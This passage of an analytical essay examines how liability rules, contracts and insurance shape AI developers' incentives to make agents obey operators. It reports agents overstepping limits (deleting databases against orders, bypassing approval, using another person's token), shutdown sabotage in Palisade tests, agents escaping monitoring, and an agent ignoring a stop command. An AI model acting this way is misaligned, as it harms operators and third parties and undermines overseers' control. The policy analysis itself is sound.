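Liability also has less effect on companies that cannot pay. If the developer in the model had only $60 million, strict liability would bankrupt it with or without the training, since it would owe at least $150 million either way. It would therefore have no financial reason to spend $50 million on the training. Negligence works better in this case because the developer could meet the standard by paying for the training, owe nothing and keep $10 million. Shavell suggests making a second company liable if it has some control over the one that cannot pay. This could help when a small agent provider uses a rich developer's model.

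Dividing a loss between companies can weaken the incentive too. If four companies each had to pay a quarter of every loss, the training would save the developer only $37.5 million, less than it costs. The other three would also save money, so they could agree to pay part of the cost. Shavell credits William Landes and Posner with showing in 1980 that a negligence rule avoids the problem if courts set the right standards, because a company that is careless when the others are careful is liable for the whole loss.

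According to Posner, studies show that negligence liability reduces accidents, including car accidents. Shavell suspects that its effect on driving may be small because drivers already fear being hurt themselves. A developer is in less danger from its own carelessness, because the database its agent deletes usually belongs to someone else. Liability may therefore change developers' behaviour more than drivers'.

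### Whether liability rewards corrigibility

Legal scholars discussed in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) argue that liability would encourage companies to design safer products. But a safer agent is not necessarily easier to correct or stop. A developer that had to pay for every loss would look for the cheapest way to reduce its payments, which might not be training the model to be more obedient.

A developer could start by warning operators. Where the law lets a warning shift responsibility to the operator, the developer saves money even if the number of losses stays the same. A specific warning might also persuade operators to restrict the agent's access, but it would not make the agent more likely to stop when told.

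Approval prompts prevent losses, but operators bear much of their cost. Suppose an agent asks for approval 20 times a day, each request takes ten seconds, and the operator's time is worth $50 an hour. Over 250 working days, this costs each operator about $694. Across a million operators, the total is $694 million, more than twice the $300 million in losses the prompts are meant to prevent. If the prompts prevented 90% of those losses, a fully liable developer would save $270 million a year and might add them even though they cost operators more than that, unless enough annoyed customers left.

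If the agent asked for approval only before serious actions, perhaps 100 times a year, the operators' time would cost about $14 million in total. If these requests also prevented 90% of losses, they would be a much better investment than the $50 million training programme.

A developer could also remove functions, such as the ability to delete files, so that an agent cannot delete a database against orders. But if that ability is worth $400 a year to each of a million operators, removing it costs them $400 million to avoid $300 million of losses. The developer would take that cost into account only to the extent that customers paid less or left.

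Prompts and restrictions work only if the agent cannot get around them. The coding agent discussed in Singapore released its fix without the approval it needed. If agents got around half of the prompts, the prompts would prevent 45% of losses instead of 90%. Training agents to comply with them would then be worth up to $135 million a year to a fully liable developer. Liability might therefore give developers a stronger incentive to make agents corrigible as agents become better at evading controls.

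Liability for damage also does not cover most failures that do no damage. If an agent carries on after a command to stop but happens to break nothing, nobody has a loss to claim for, even though the agent has the same fault as one that empties a database. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If most of those incidents harmed nobody outside the company, a duty to pay for harm would have given OpenAI little immediate reason to fix the faults behind them. A far-sighted developer would still treat such incidents as a sign of future claims.

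### Obeying operators and refusing harmful orders

An agent can cause harm by going beyond its user's wishes, which Riedl and Desai (2025) call the "errant tool problem" in *AI Agents and the Law*, or by carrying out a malicious user's orders, which they call the "bad tool problem". Making agents more obedient helps with the first problem but makes the second worse. They point out that an operator's authority never overrides the law, and that safety training will often make an AI refuse a malicious request.

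Liability to operators and liability to third parties can therefore encourage different behaviour.

| Instruction | What liability to the operator encourages | What liability to third parties encourages |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not delete anything" | Obeying | Obeying, if other people depend on the data |
| "Break into our competitor's files" | Little either way, since the operator could hardly claim damages for a refusal | Refusing |
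| "Stop", during a routine task | Stopping | Usually stopping |
| "Stop", halfway through moving a hospital's patient records | Stopping | Possibly finishing, if stopping would make the records unusable |

An agent can usually avoid harming others and still accept correction and shutdown. If its operator tells it to break into a competitor's files, for example, it can do both by doing nothing. The hospital example is harder, because the agent might protect patients by ignoring a command to stop. A developer could train the agent to explain the danger and then stop if the operator insists. This would keep the agent corrigible but might expose the developer to a claim from the patients. If the developer instead trained the agent to finish whenever it judged that stopping was dangerous, the agent might also ignore a stop command when its judgement was wrong.

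Under the standard American contracts, developers stand to lose more to third parties than to operators. A $300,000 loss costs the developer at most $2,400 if the operator suffers it and the contract's liability cap holds. If a third party suffers the same loss and has a one in ten chance of recovering the full amount from the developer, the expected cost is $30,000, or 12.5 times as much. A developer that considered only its legal costs would therefore spend more on making its agents refuse harmful orders than on making them respect a limit that protects the operator's own data. An indemnity like the one in OpenAI's business agreement can reduce the difference, since a solvent customer might end up paying the third party's $300,000.

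## What insurers, customers and regulators have made developers change

No insurer appears to have published lower premiums for agents that follow instructions better. Suppliers changed their products after the best-known losses, apparently more because of bad publicity than lawsuits. Those changes limited the damage a disobedient agent could do or made disobedience easier to notice, but did not make the underlying model more obedient.

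### Existing insurance and an operator's own agent

Cyber insurance covers the cost of events such as hacking and ransomware. It usually includes income lost during an outage, which is commonly the largest part of a claim (Carrier Management, 2026). But the insurer usually has to pay only if a listed event has happened, such as a "security failure" or "unauthorized access". The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a valid key. Salangsang (2026) points out in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* that such a case has no attacker and possibly no insured event.

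An explicit instruction might help the operator's insurance claim. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) suggests that cover may differ when software makes a poor decision within its authority. An operator that had banned the action could argue that the agent lacked that authority, so its access was unauthorised. The insurer would reply that the operator had given the agent access. The outcome depends on the policy wording, which varies between insurers. QBE told Reuters that its cyber policies still cover AI when it leads to a conventional cyber incident, but some insurers may not treat an agent's expensive decision as a cyber event.

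Other policies cover other parts of the loss.

| Loss | Policy most likely to apply | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring data, and income lost in an outage | Cyber | No intruder, so possibly no insured event |
| Claims from the operator's customers over bad service | Professional liability, also called errors and omissions | The policy may exclude AI |
| Injury to other people or damage to their property | General liability | The AI exclusions introduced in 2026 |
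| Money the agent spent against orders | Crime | Usually requires theft or fraud by a person |

If the rental firms had sued PocketOS, it would have claimed on its professional liability policy, which would not normally pay for the company's own repairs.

Most existing policies don't mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover. They have not priced the risk, and a court may have to decide whether the policy includes it. More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is silent, according to a report Douglas cites in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* In a 2026 survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI.

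### The 2026 exclusions

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which includes any model trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". The definition depends on what the model can do, so the exclusion would probably apply to an agent's actions as well as its text.

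The exclusion takes little coverage away from a firm like PocketOS, because ISO's standard general liability form has excluded lost electronic data since 2004. It matters more when an agent controls machinery or gives advice that gets someone hurt.

The insurer Berkley's "absolute" exclusion is a greater threat to operators. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone, and Berkley wrote it for several kinds of policy, including professional liability. PocketOS would have had no cover for the rental firms' claims if its policy had contained that clause.

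Nobody knows how many policies now exclude AI. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to do so, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, but approval doesn't require an insurer to use the exclusion. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO exclusions, did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A co-founder of Testudo predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately, but his company sells replacement cover and would benefit if they did.

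Leading cyber insurers, by contrast, have added clauses that expressly cover security failures caused by AI. These clauses often have their own, lower limit. In Salangsang's example, a policy with $5 million of cyber cover pays at most $500,000 on an AI claim. Some insurers also exclude a single AI failure that hits many customers at once. An executive at the broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb one $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error.

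### Policies written for agents

The American insurer Cowbell will sell the policy that comes closest to covering disobedience by an AI agent, offering it to small and medium-sized businesses from 1 January 2027. It applies when an AI tool "exceeds its authorized scope" or "acts without required approval", according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). The operator would not have to show that anyone broke into its systems. The policy may cover the cost of investigating the incident, money lost through unapproved actions, and charges run up by an agent stuck in a loop.

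It is not entirely clear from the announcement whether the policy covers purely financial claims by third parties. The announcement lists claims over discrimination, copyright, injury and property damage, none of which fits a rental firm that lost a Saturday's income. But *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes one of Cowbell's own examples, in which a bookkeeping agent files wrong tax returns and the clients sue over penalties and interest, which are purely financial losses. Cowbell has not published a price or a limit.

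Other insurers have published limits. Armilla AI (2026) raised its limit to $25 million per organisation in January and extended its cover for autonomous agents. Chaucer combines Armilla's policy with $10 million of its own cyber cover, and the two companies have agreed in advance how to divide a claim. Armilla's part covers an agent's actions when no cyber event has occurred, a situation in which PocketOS might have had no cover. PYMNTS reports limits across the market of $2 million to $50 million and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year.

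Insurers examine applicants in very different ways. Testudo promises not to carry out invasive audits. Cowbell looks at how a business monitors its AI tools, what authority the tools have and what controls apply to them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) requires technical tests. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, says its product went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories before the company obtained cover. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), the start-up Harbor plans to go further by watching a company's agents, blocking bad actions and insuring the remaining risk.

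### Whether obedience earns a discount

AIUC comes closest to charging less for agents that obey their operators. Fortune (2025) reported that it planned from the start to set prices that reflect "how safe the system is", and its certification addresses unauthorised actions. But it has not published how much a better result would lower the premium. Insurers set premiums for standard technology policies by revenue, staff numbers, sector and past claims, without considering the model's behaviour, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*.

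A discount could matter a lot. In the earlier example with a million operators, disobedience cost each operator an average of $300 a year, and training cut this to $150. If an insurer kept a quarter of each premium for costs and profit, it would charge $400 before the training and $200 after. The $200 saving is about four times the $48.80 per operator that the developer needed to recover. Operators would also see the saving on their bills, without having to estimate the risk themselves.

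The insurer would first need proof that the training worked. With 10,000 customers on each version of the model, it would expect ten losses a year from the old version and five from the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. With 100,000 customers on each, the difference would be convincing, but the developer might have replaced both versions by then. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends using test results in place of past claims. The lead author works for AIUC, which sells such tests.

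Tests also have limits. Even if all 5,835 of ElevenLabs' tests had concerned a single ban and the agent had passed every one, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in 2,000. At that rate, an operator that relied on the ban once a day would see a breach about every five years.

Insurers in other fields have charged safer customers less. Trout and colleagues report discounts of up to 25% for good cyber security, and nuclear premiums that differ by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports. There is some evidence that pressure from insurers reduces losses. In a survey of German businesses, cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured firms and by 250% across the economy. But firms that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with, and many scholars doubt that cyber insurers have improved security.

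So far, most of the pressure from agent insurance falls on operators. An insurer that asks about permissions, monitoring and human approval rewards precautions an operator can take. If it knew which models were more obedient, it could also reward operators for choosing them.

Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures in the model itself for now, because three developers supply more than 80% of deployments and one defect could affect thousands of policyholders. An operator whose policy had that exclusion would be uninsured if the model caused the disobedience, and would have only a capped claim against its supplier. Insurers would often struggle to apply the exclusion, because they would have to separate a fault in the model from a fault in the agent built around it. To tell which is at fault, Trout and colleagues suggest running the same prompts on the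 model alone, which requires detailed logs.

Even an insurer that pays the operator's loss in full would recover little from the developer. It can usually take over the operator's claim against the developer, but the same limits apply. If the operator's contract capped damages at $2,400, the insurer could recover no more than that.

### What suppliers changed after losses

Replit reacted fastest. Over the weekend after Lemkin's post of 18 July 2025, it began automatically separating test databases from live ones, as Masad announced on X. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan and chat without changing the code, which addressed Lemkin's complaint that the agent had ignored a code freeze.

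No lawsuit or regulatory action had become public by then, so neither seems likely to have caused the change. Public embarrassment and the fear of losing customers are harder to separate as causes, because Lemkin's audience included many potential customers. Replit doesn't seem to have lost many customers. Its reported annualised revenue rose from about $100 million in June 2025 to $150 million in September, though it might have grown faster without the incident.

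Railway offers a better comparison. It left immediate deletion in place after another customer lost a volume on 13 April 2026. Twelve days later Crane's post about PocketOS spread around the world, and Railway then added a delay that gives customers time to cancel such deletions. Although the losses were similar, the second got more publicity, which suggests that publicity prompted the change. But Railway may also have acted because a second loss within two weeks convinced its engineers that they had a pattern to fix, or because Crane had contacted lawyers.

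OpenAI widened the monitoring of its own agents after they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It had noticed escapes in May but carried on. After the attack it faced Hugging Face's public account, questions from state attorneys general, a lawsuit in September and another in November. These pressures overlapped, and OpenAI also had its own reasons to keep control of its agents, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. The November lawsuit could have influenced OpenAI's earlier actions only insofar as the company's lawyers expected it.

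Regulators and courts have had less visible influence on suppliers' products. The Guangzhou Internet Court's order against an agent's developer came from an unfair-competition dispute, and no court has yet granted the order California wants against OpenAI.

Replit and Railway fixed their problems with ordinary software. A separate database or a delayed deletion protects the operator no matter which model the agent runs on or how badly it behaves. Training a model to respect a code freeze is harder, and neither company trained the model involved. Anthropic, which made the model behind the PocketOS agent, has not publicly linked any change in its training to the PocketOS deletion.

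### Published measures of disobedience

Developers publish some test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026, gives the model 0.88 out of 1 on a test of whether it avoids destroying a user's work, compared with 0.76 for the previous version. OpenAI had trained the model with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded it for leaving those edits alone. The improvement is good evidence that developers can reduce destructive behaviour when they try. Because OpenAI designed the test to provoke mistakes, the score does not mean that the model destroys something in 12% of ordinary sessions.

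Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from the same month, described a failure much like the one at PocketOS. The model needed to log in to GitHub, a site for storing code, so it found and used another person's access token without asking its user. The Cursor agent ran on the same model, so a careful reader of the card could have seen the danger, and a claimant could cite it to show that Anthropic had foreseen such behaviour. But a buyer cannot tell from one example how often the model does this or whether a rival does it less.

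Independent researchers have tested several developers' models on the same tasks. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, Palisade Research, 2025) gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down partway through. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 workplace scenarios where breaking a rule helped them reach a target.

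| Test | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's coding test | Destroying a user's work | Score of 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex, up from 0.76 |
| Palisade's shutdown test | Sabotaging the shutdown script | 79 of 100 runs for OpenAI's o3, or 7 of 100 when told to allow the shutdown |
| Li and colleagues' workplace test | Breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule | 1.3% to 71.4% of runs, depending on the model |

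Palisade's test measures disobedience most directly. The explicit instruction prevented most of the sabotage, but o3 still disobeyed it in 7% of runs. The workplace test shows how much models can differ, though some of its rules came from law or ethics rather than from an operator.

A buyer cannot combine these results into a ranking, because each test defines failure differently and developers have since replaced most of the models. The agent provider's instructions and approval steps can also change how a model behaves, so a result for Claude alone may not hold for Claude inside Cursor. Buyers need someone who sells none of these agents to measure how often each finished agent breaks the same set of explicit bans. No such comparison seems to be in general use.

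### What liability has done in other industries

The most direct evidence on liability caps comes from medicine. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zabinski and Black compared hospitals in five American states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005 with hospitals in states without new caps. They found that preventable complications rose by roughly 16% in the states with new caps. Lower liability seems to have made care less safe, even though most doctors had insurance and a reputation to protect. A $2,400 cap on an agent supplier's liability is far stricter than those states' caps. But it may affect safety less, because injured patients often sue, while few operators would bring a claim over a deleted database even without a cap.

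Liability can also encourage precautions that achieve nothing. Frakes and Gruber, in *Defensive Medicine* (2019), studied a rule that barred American soldiers from suing over their treatment in military hospitals but let their families sue over theirs. Soldiers' hospital care cost about 5% less than it would have with a right to sue, and the study found no measurable harm to their health. The equivalent for an agent would be an approval prompt that protects the developer in court but that operators click through without reading.

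A 1994 American law ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old, and owners and pilots apparently became more careful as a result. Helland and Tabarrok, in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), compared aircraft on either side of that age and found that losing the right to sue reduced the probability of an accident by about 14%. Operators of AI agents might likewise keep better backups if they lost their right to compensation, although they have less at stake than a pilot. The study is weak evidence about manufacturers, since a change in the law cannot improve the design of a plane built 18 years earlier. An AI developer can update its model at any time, so liability has more scope to influence what it does.

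In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Viscusi and Moore compared large American manufacturers with different liability costs. At average levels, those costs raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%, but very high costs reduced it. The 15% figure covers all research, so it does not show how much went into safety.

Galasso and Luo studied a case of very high liability in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). After the maker of a faulty jaw implant went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Patents for implants fell by about 36% compared with those for other medical devices.

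When a small agent provider cannot pay, the model developer is in a similar legal position to DuPont. But DuPont earned almost nothing from implants and could leave the market at little cost. Anthropic and OpenAI earn much of their revenue from agents, so they would be more likely to raise prices, restrict risky uses or improve their models than to stop selling. A developer that gives its model away earns nothing from the agents built on it and might well withdraw.

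## Proposals to make developers bear more of the loss

Raising a supplier's liability cap tenfold would still give a developer too little reason to pay for better training, but making the developer liable for the whole loss would give it ample reason. Scholars and campaigners have proposed several ways to move towards full liability. The strictest proposals apply only to catastrophes, so they would not help a firm that loses its database. Those that might help such a firm are less developed, and contracts could often still pass the cost to someone else.

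### Two rules in the million-operator model

In the earlier example, a million operators together suffer 1,000 losses a year of $300,000 each, and training that costs $50 million halves the number of losses.

| Rule | Developer pays without training | Developer pays with training | Saving | Saving minus cost of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,400 cap | $2.4 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | -$48.8 million |
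| $24,000 cap | $24 million | $12 million | $12 million | -$38 million |
| Full liability | $300 million | $150 million | $150 million | $100 million |

With the $24,000 cap, the developer would still invest only if it received about 28% of its customers' remaining gain through higher prices or loyalty, compared with 33% under the present cap.

The table assumes that every operator claims and wins. If only one loss in five led to payment, the training would save a fully liable developer $30 million. The training is worth its cost only if at least a third of losses lead to payment, so rules on evidence can matter as much as the cap.

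The table also leaves out operators' precautions. In the earlier case, a $60 backup halves each loss, and both the training and the backups are worth their cost to society. If every operator has a backup, the training prevents $75 million of losses, and the developer will pay for the training only if it bears more than two-thirds of each loss. If the developer has done the training, a backup saves an operator $75 a year on average, and the operator will buy one only if it bears more than four-fifths of each loss. No fixed split meets both conditions. A court could solve this by making the developer pay in full, but only to operators that kept a working backup.

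This analysis also omits small suppliers. A supplier with 1,000 customers could never afford the training, so full liability would cost it $300 a year per customer, compared with $200 for the large developer, including training. Its customers already bear that $300, so passing it on in the price would only make the cost visible. The greater danger is that, in about one year in twelve, such a supplier would face three or more losses, which would take at least $900,000 of its $2.4 million revenue.

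### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who pays the victim first | What the victim must prove | What a contract could still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for catastrophes | Any major developer behind the model | That the model caused harm on a catastrophic scale | How developers divide the cost among themselves |
| Punitive damages for near misses | The developer | The harm, and the size of the larger risk | Possibly an operator's claim, but not a stranger's |
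| "Reasonable Agent" standard | The company that left out a safeguard | That the missing safeguard led to the harm | An informed, specific waiver can reduce an operator's award |
| Shared strict liability | A company named by law | The damage and its cause, and perhaps a defect | Who bears the cost in the end |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | Whatever the underlying liability rule requires | The premium and the safety conditions |
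| Companies run by AI | The AI-run company | That it committed an ordinary legal wrong | How much authority each agent has |

### Strict liability for catastrophes

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, University of Houston law professor Gabriel Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, activities for which people are already strictly liable. He thinks courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court would probably not ask whether a developer should have released a poorly understood model at all.

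American courts could apply strict liability without new legislation, because they already have a doctrine on abnormally dangerous activities. But the doctrine requires a "highly significant risk of physical harm", according to Weil's summary in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. A court would have to interpret the doctrine very broadly to cover a loss such as a deleted database.

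The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would let victims sue any major developer that had contributed to the AI model, and they would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The bill would apply only if the harm included at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year. The losses in the million-operator model total $300 million, so the developer would owe nothing under the bill.

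The bill would not cover smaller harms, but it would strictly limit developers' use of contracts to avoid liability. It would override liability caps and arbitration clauses and bar developers from making customers indemnify them. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), criticizes developers for pushing liability onto smaller firms that can do little to test or fix a model. The bill therefore exempts agent providers, operators and users, although other laws would still apply to them.

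A companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would treat the most advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It fits an ordinary case of disobedience better than the bill it accompanies, but the victim would have to show a defect. It would also allow joint liability across the whole supply chain, which could leave a small agent provider liable for the full claim.

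Critics fear that liability on this scale would slow useful work. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that it could bring the dynamism of the American software industry to "a dramatic halt". Weil replies that liability slows a developer only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits, and that in such cases society should want it to slow down.

That reply is convincing for a company that can charge for its product's benefits. It is weaker for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because a developer that earns nothing from most uses might withhold a model that would do more good than harm. The institute's bill limits the burden by holding the developer liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release. Its supporters can also argue that developers have more reason to test a model before release if they cannot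 recall it afterward.

A cap on liability would limit the burden on every developer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours liability that is "strict, limited, and exclusive" for a narrow set of catastrophes. Under exclusive liability, victims could sue only the developer. American law has capped the liability of nuclear plants since 1957, but Weil rejects the comparison with AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, whereas nobody can yet write rules that guarantee a safe AI model, so AI safety has to depend more on the threat of liability.

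Another dispute is whether victims should rely on their own insurance. *Law Proofing the Future* calls private insurance a more efficient answer to unexpected losses than strict liability. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, adds that strict liability makes people pay for insurance twice, once for their own policy and again through higher prices that cover the supplier's. This argument is strongest for injuries that health insurance already covers. It is weaker for a business whose insurer can reclaim the money from the developer, and it does not apply to a business whose policy excludes AI.

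### Punitive damages for risks no company could pay for

Even under strict liability, once damages would bankrupt a company, increasing them doesn't deter it further. Weil therefore proposes charging developers for extreme risks when a smaller accident reveals them, before a catastrophe happens. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial tricks people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The developer would compensate them and also pay punitive damages for the risk that the same fault would have led to a catastrophe.

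Weil sets out the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)*

*S* is the punitive award to one victim. *N* is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate, *C_P* is the victim's own loss, and *C_T* is all the harm the developer can expect to compensate. The last fraction compares this kind of accident with the average one. It is high if the precautions that prevent such accidents also make a catastrophe much less likely.

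Suppose a release carried a one in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, so that *N* is $1 billion, and suppose *C_T* is $100 million. A victim who lost $300,000 would receive an extra $3 million if preventing that kind of accident did an average amount to prevent a catastrophe. If it did only a fifth as much, the extra award would be $600,000.

Weil's punitive damages proposal is the only one here that would directly make developers pay more for poor corrigibility. Weil lists resistance to shutdown among the signs of extreme risk, so an agent that evaded an approval step and deleted a database might cost its developer far more than one that misread an order and bought too many chairs. A developer that only delayed deletions would pay less compensation, but its total punitive damages would stay about the same unless it also reduced the larger risk.

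Weil's proposal would require substantial changes to American law. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. A jury would also need an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, on which experts disagree widely. Weil suggests basing the estimate on tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and accepts that several estimates might be reasonable.

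The method also depends on small accidents being much more common than catastrophes. If there were 1,000 small accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but if there were only ten, they would probably have too little effect. Weil concedes that a developer might suppress the small accidents without making its models any safer. Weil would therefore give most weight to accidents closely linked to the extreme risk.

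Ramakrishnan (2026) considers liability after the event inadequate by itself and "in certain respects perverse". Ramakrishnan points out that society relies on developers to discover the risks. But a company that expects its research to be used as evidence in court has a reason to do less of it. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work before anything goes wrong.

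### The Reasonable Agent standard

Yao would keep fault-based liability but make fault easier to see. Under the proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard, a court would look for four features:

- The agent describes any high-risk action and gets the user's approval before taking it.
- It shows its sources and how uncertain it is when a user may rely on its advice.
- It checks during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
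- It keeps records that nobody can alter unnoticed.

Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already ask before some technical steps, such as running a command or connecting to a network. Yao would also require approval for actions with serious legal or financial consequences. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an agent had written and published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its code. The operator had let the agent blog and had not reviewed the post. Under Yao's standard, the supplier could be liable for letting the agent publish without a review step, and the operator's share of liability would depend on how much freedom it had knowingly given the agent.

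The standard separates careful suppliers from careless ones, and even a small company can add an approval step. But a supplier could add every required feature, skip training the agent to obey, and still sell a disobedient agent.

Yao admits that nobody has tested whether the features work. Users may approve requests out of habit, and frequent checks may lead them to look for workarounds. Suppliers would also design the records that courts rely on. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, studies this problem in medicine, where developers can shape both an AI's recommendations and the record that later determines their liability. Chan concludes that the best rule depends on what the record can show. Yao's rule against suppliers with missing logs would also apply to suppliers with selective logs.

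### Singapore's options

Lawyers consulted by IMDA considered strict liability for ordinary agents, such as a personal assistant. A defined group, such as the model developer, the agent provider and the business using the agent, would share liability. The victim could claim from any of them, and they would then divide the cost according to how much control each had. Dividing the cost could take years, so the law might name one company to pay first, either because it has the money or because it is closest to the victim.

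In Alice's case, Company Y might have to pay the cloud provider for the break-in and then try to recover the money from the model developer. The provider would not have to answer the hardest technical questions, but Company Y would, and it might run out of money before it recovered anything. Making the developer pay the provider directly would avoid that problem, though the developer knows the least about how customers use the agent.

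Some of the lawyers worried that open-ended liability might keep companies out of the market, since harm from an agent can spread unpredictably. The group considered several limits. A monetary cap would make the risk easier to insure, but in the million-operator model a low cap achieves little. Liability could also stop one or two steps from the agent, which might cover the cloud provider but not the people whose files it stored. Limiting the rule to high-risk uses would require deciding whether a coding agent qualifies, and a rule for consumer cases only would exclude PocketOS.

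Another objection was that strict liability treats a developer that invested in testing the same as one that did not. This is true of any single claim but not across a year's claims, since a fully liable developer in the million-operator model pays $150 million less if it does the training. Some members also replied that a careful developer still chose to release an agent it knew to be unpredictable.

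A milder option is to keep fault-based liability but presume some of what the victim would otherwise have to prove. If half of losses then led to payment, up from a fifth, the training would save a developer with no liability cap $75 million instead of $30 million, which is enough to justify the training. The group also suggested record-keeping requirements and a faster, simpler forum for consumers' disputes.

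None of these rules would by itself stop a powerful company from using its contract terms to make a weaker one reimburse it. A legislature would also have to restrict those terms, as the Future of Life Institute's bill does.

### Compulsory insurance

Liability does little to deter a company that cannot pay, so Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), he contrasts this with plans, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act, to have developers hire licensed private auditors. Auditors who depend on developers for business have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Insurers have less reason to be lenient because they have to pay the claims.

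Under Weil's plan, the government would set the minimum insurance cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Insurers would assess a model's risk based on its capabilities, test results and uses. A major new training run or a decision to release a model's weights would trigger a fresh assessment.

Weil answers the objection that nobody can price such risks by saying that insurers covered satellite launches before they had any record of losses. Insurers could charge more where the evidence is thin, which would reward developers for being open. He thinks an industry that raises tens of billions of dollars for computing power can afford the premiums. This argument is weak for small agent providers, but Weil's proposal concerns the most advanced developers.

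Insurance cannot cover the largest losses, because a trillion-dollar loss would bankrupt the insurer too. An insurer therefore has no more reason than an auditor to worry about one. For such losses, Weil suggests making every leading developer pay part of the cost of a catastrophe caused by any of them, with government support beyond that amount.

Compulsory insurance would also do little for operators while the liability caps remain. In the million-operator model, the insurer would cover only $2.4 million in payments a year. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue more generally that insurance probably will not work without liability.

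In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 already requires the insurer to pay first when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. A policy can exclude an owner's own losses if the owner failed to install an update that was obviously critical to safety, which gives owners a reason to be careful. Few claims, if any, have tested these rules, because the licensing scheme for self-driving vehicles was not due to take full effect until the second half of 2027.

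A similar law for agents would leave the difficult argument about software to an insurer and a developer, who can both afford experts. But the British Act covers injury and damage to property, not purely financial loss, and it excludes property in the insured person's own custody. An unchanged copy would not cover the rental firms' lost income and probably would not cover PocketOS's own data. Under the Act, the vehicle's user also buys the insurance, so operators of agents would pay the premiums, and developers would pay only when insurers recovered the money from them.

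### Sanctions on the agents themselves

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that penalising people is not enough, because owners and developers often cannot predict or monitor what an agent will do. They propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", owned by people and run by AI systems. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. If it harmed someone, it would pay from its own assets, leaving its AI managers with less money and computing power to pursue their goals.

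Each A-corp would have a digital certificate and a publicly identified owner. An AI manager could give another agent a token allowing it to spend up to $100, for example, and a seller could check the limit before accepting an order. An A-corp could not escape a claim by arguing that one of its agents had exceeded its authority. The tokens would also record who had authorised what.

The company might still have no money to pay the victim. Arbel and colleagues would give owners limited liability, partly to encourage people to use A-corps. They argue that owners would still lose their stake and that courts can already reach an owner's other assets in some cases. If these protections proved too weak, legislatures could make owners fully liable. The Future of Life Institute's bill would instead bar AI models from owning property, making contracts or being sued, so that responsibility stays with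 the companies that build them.

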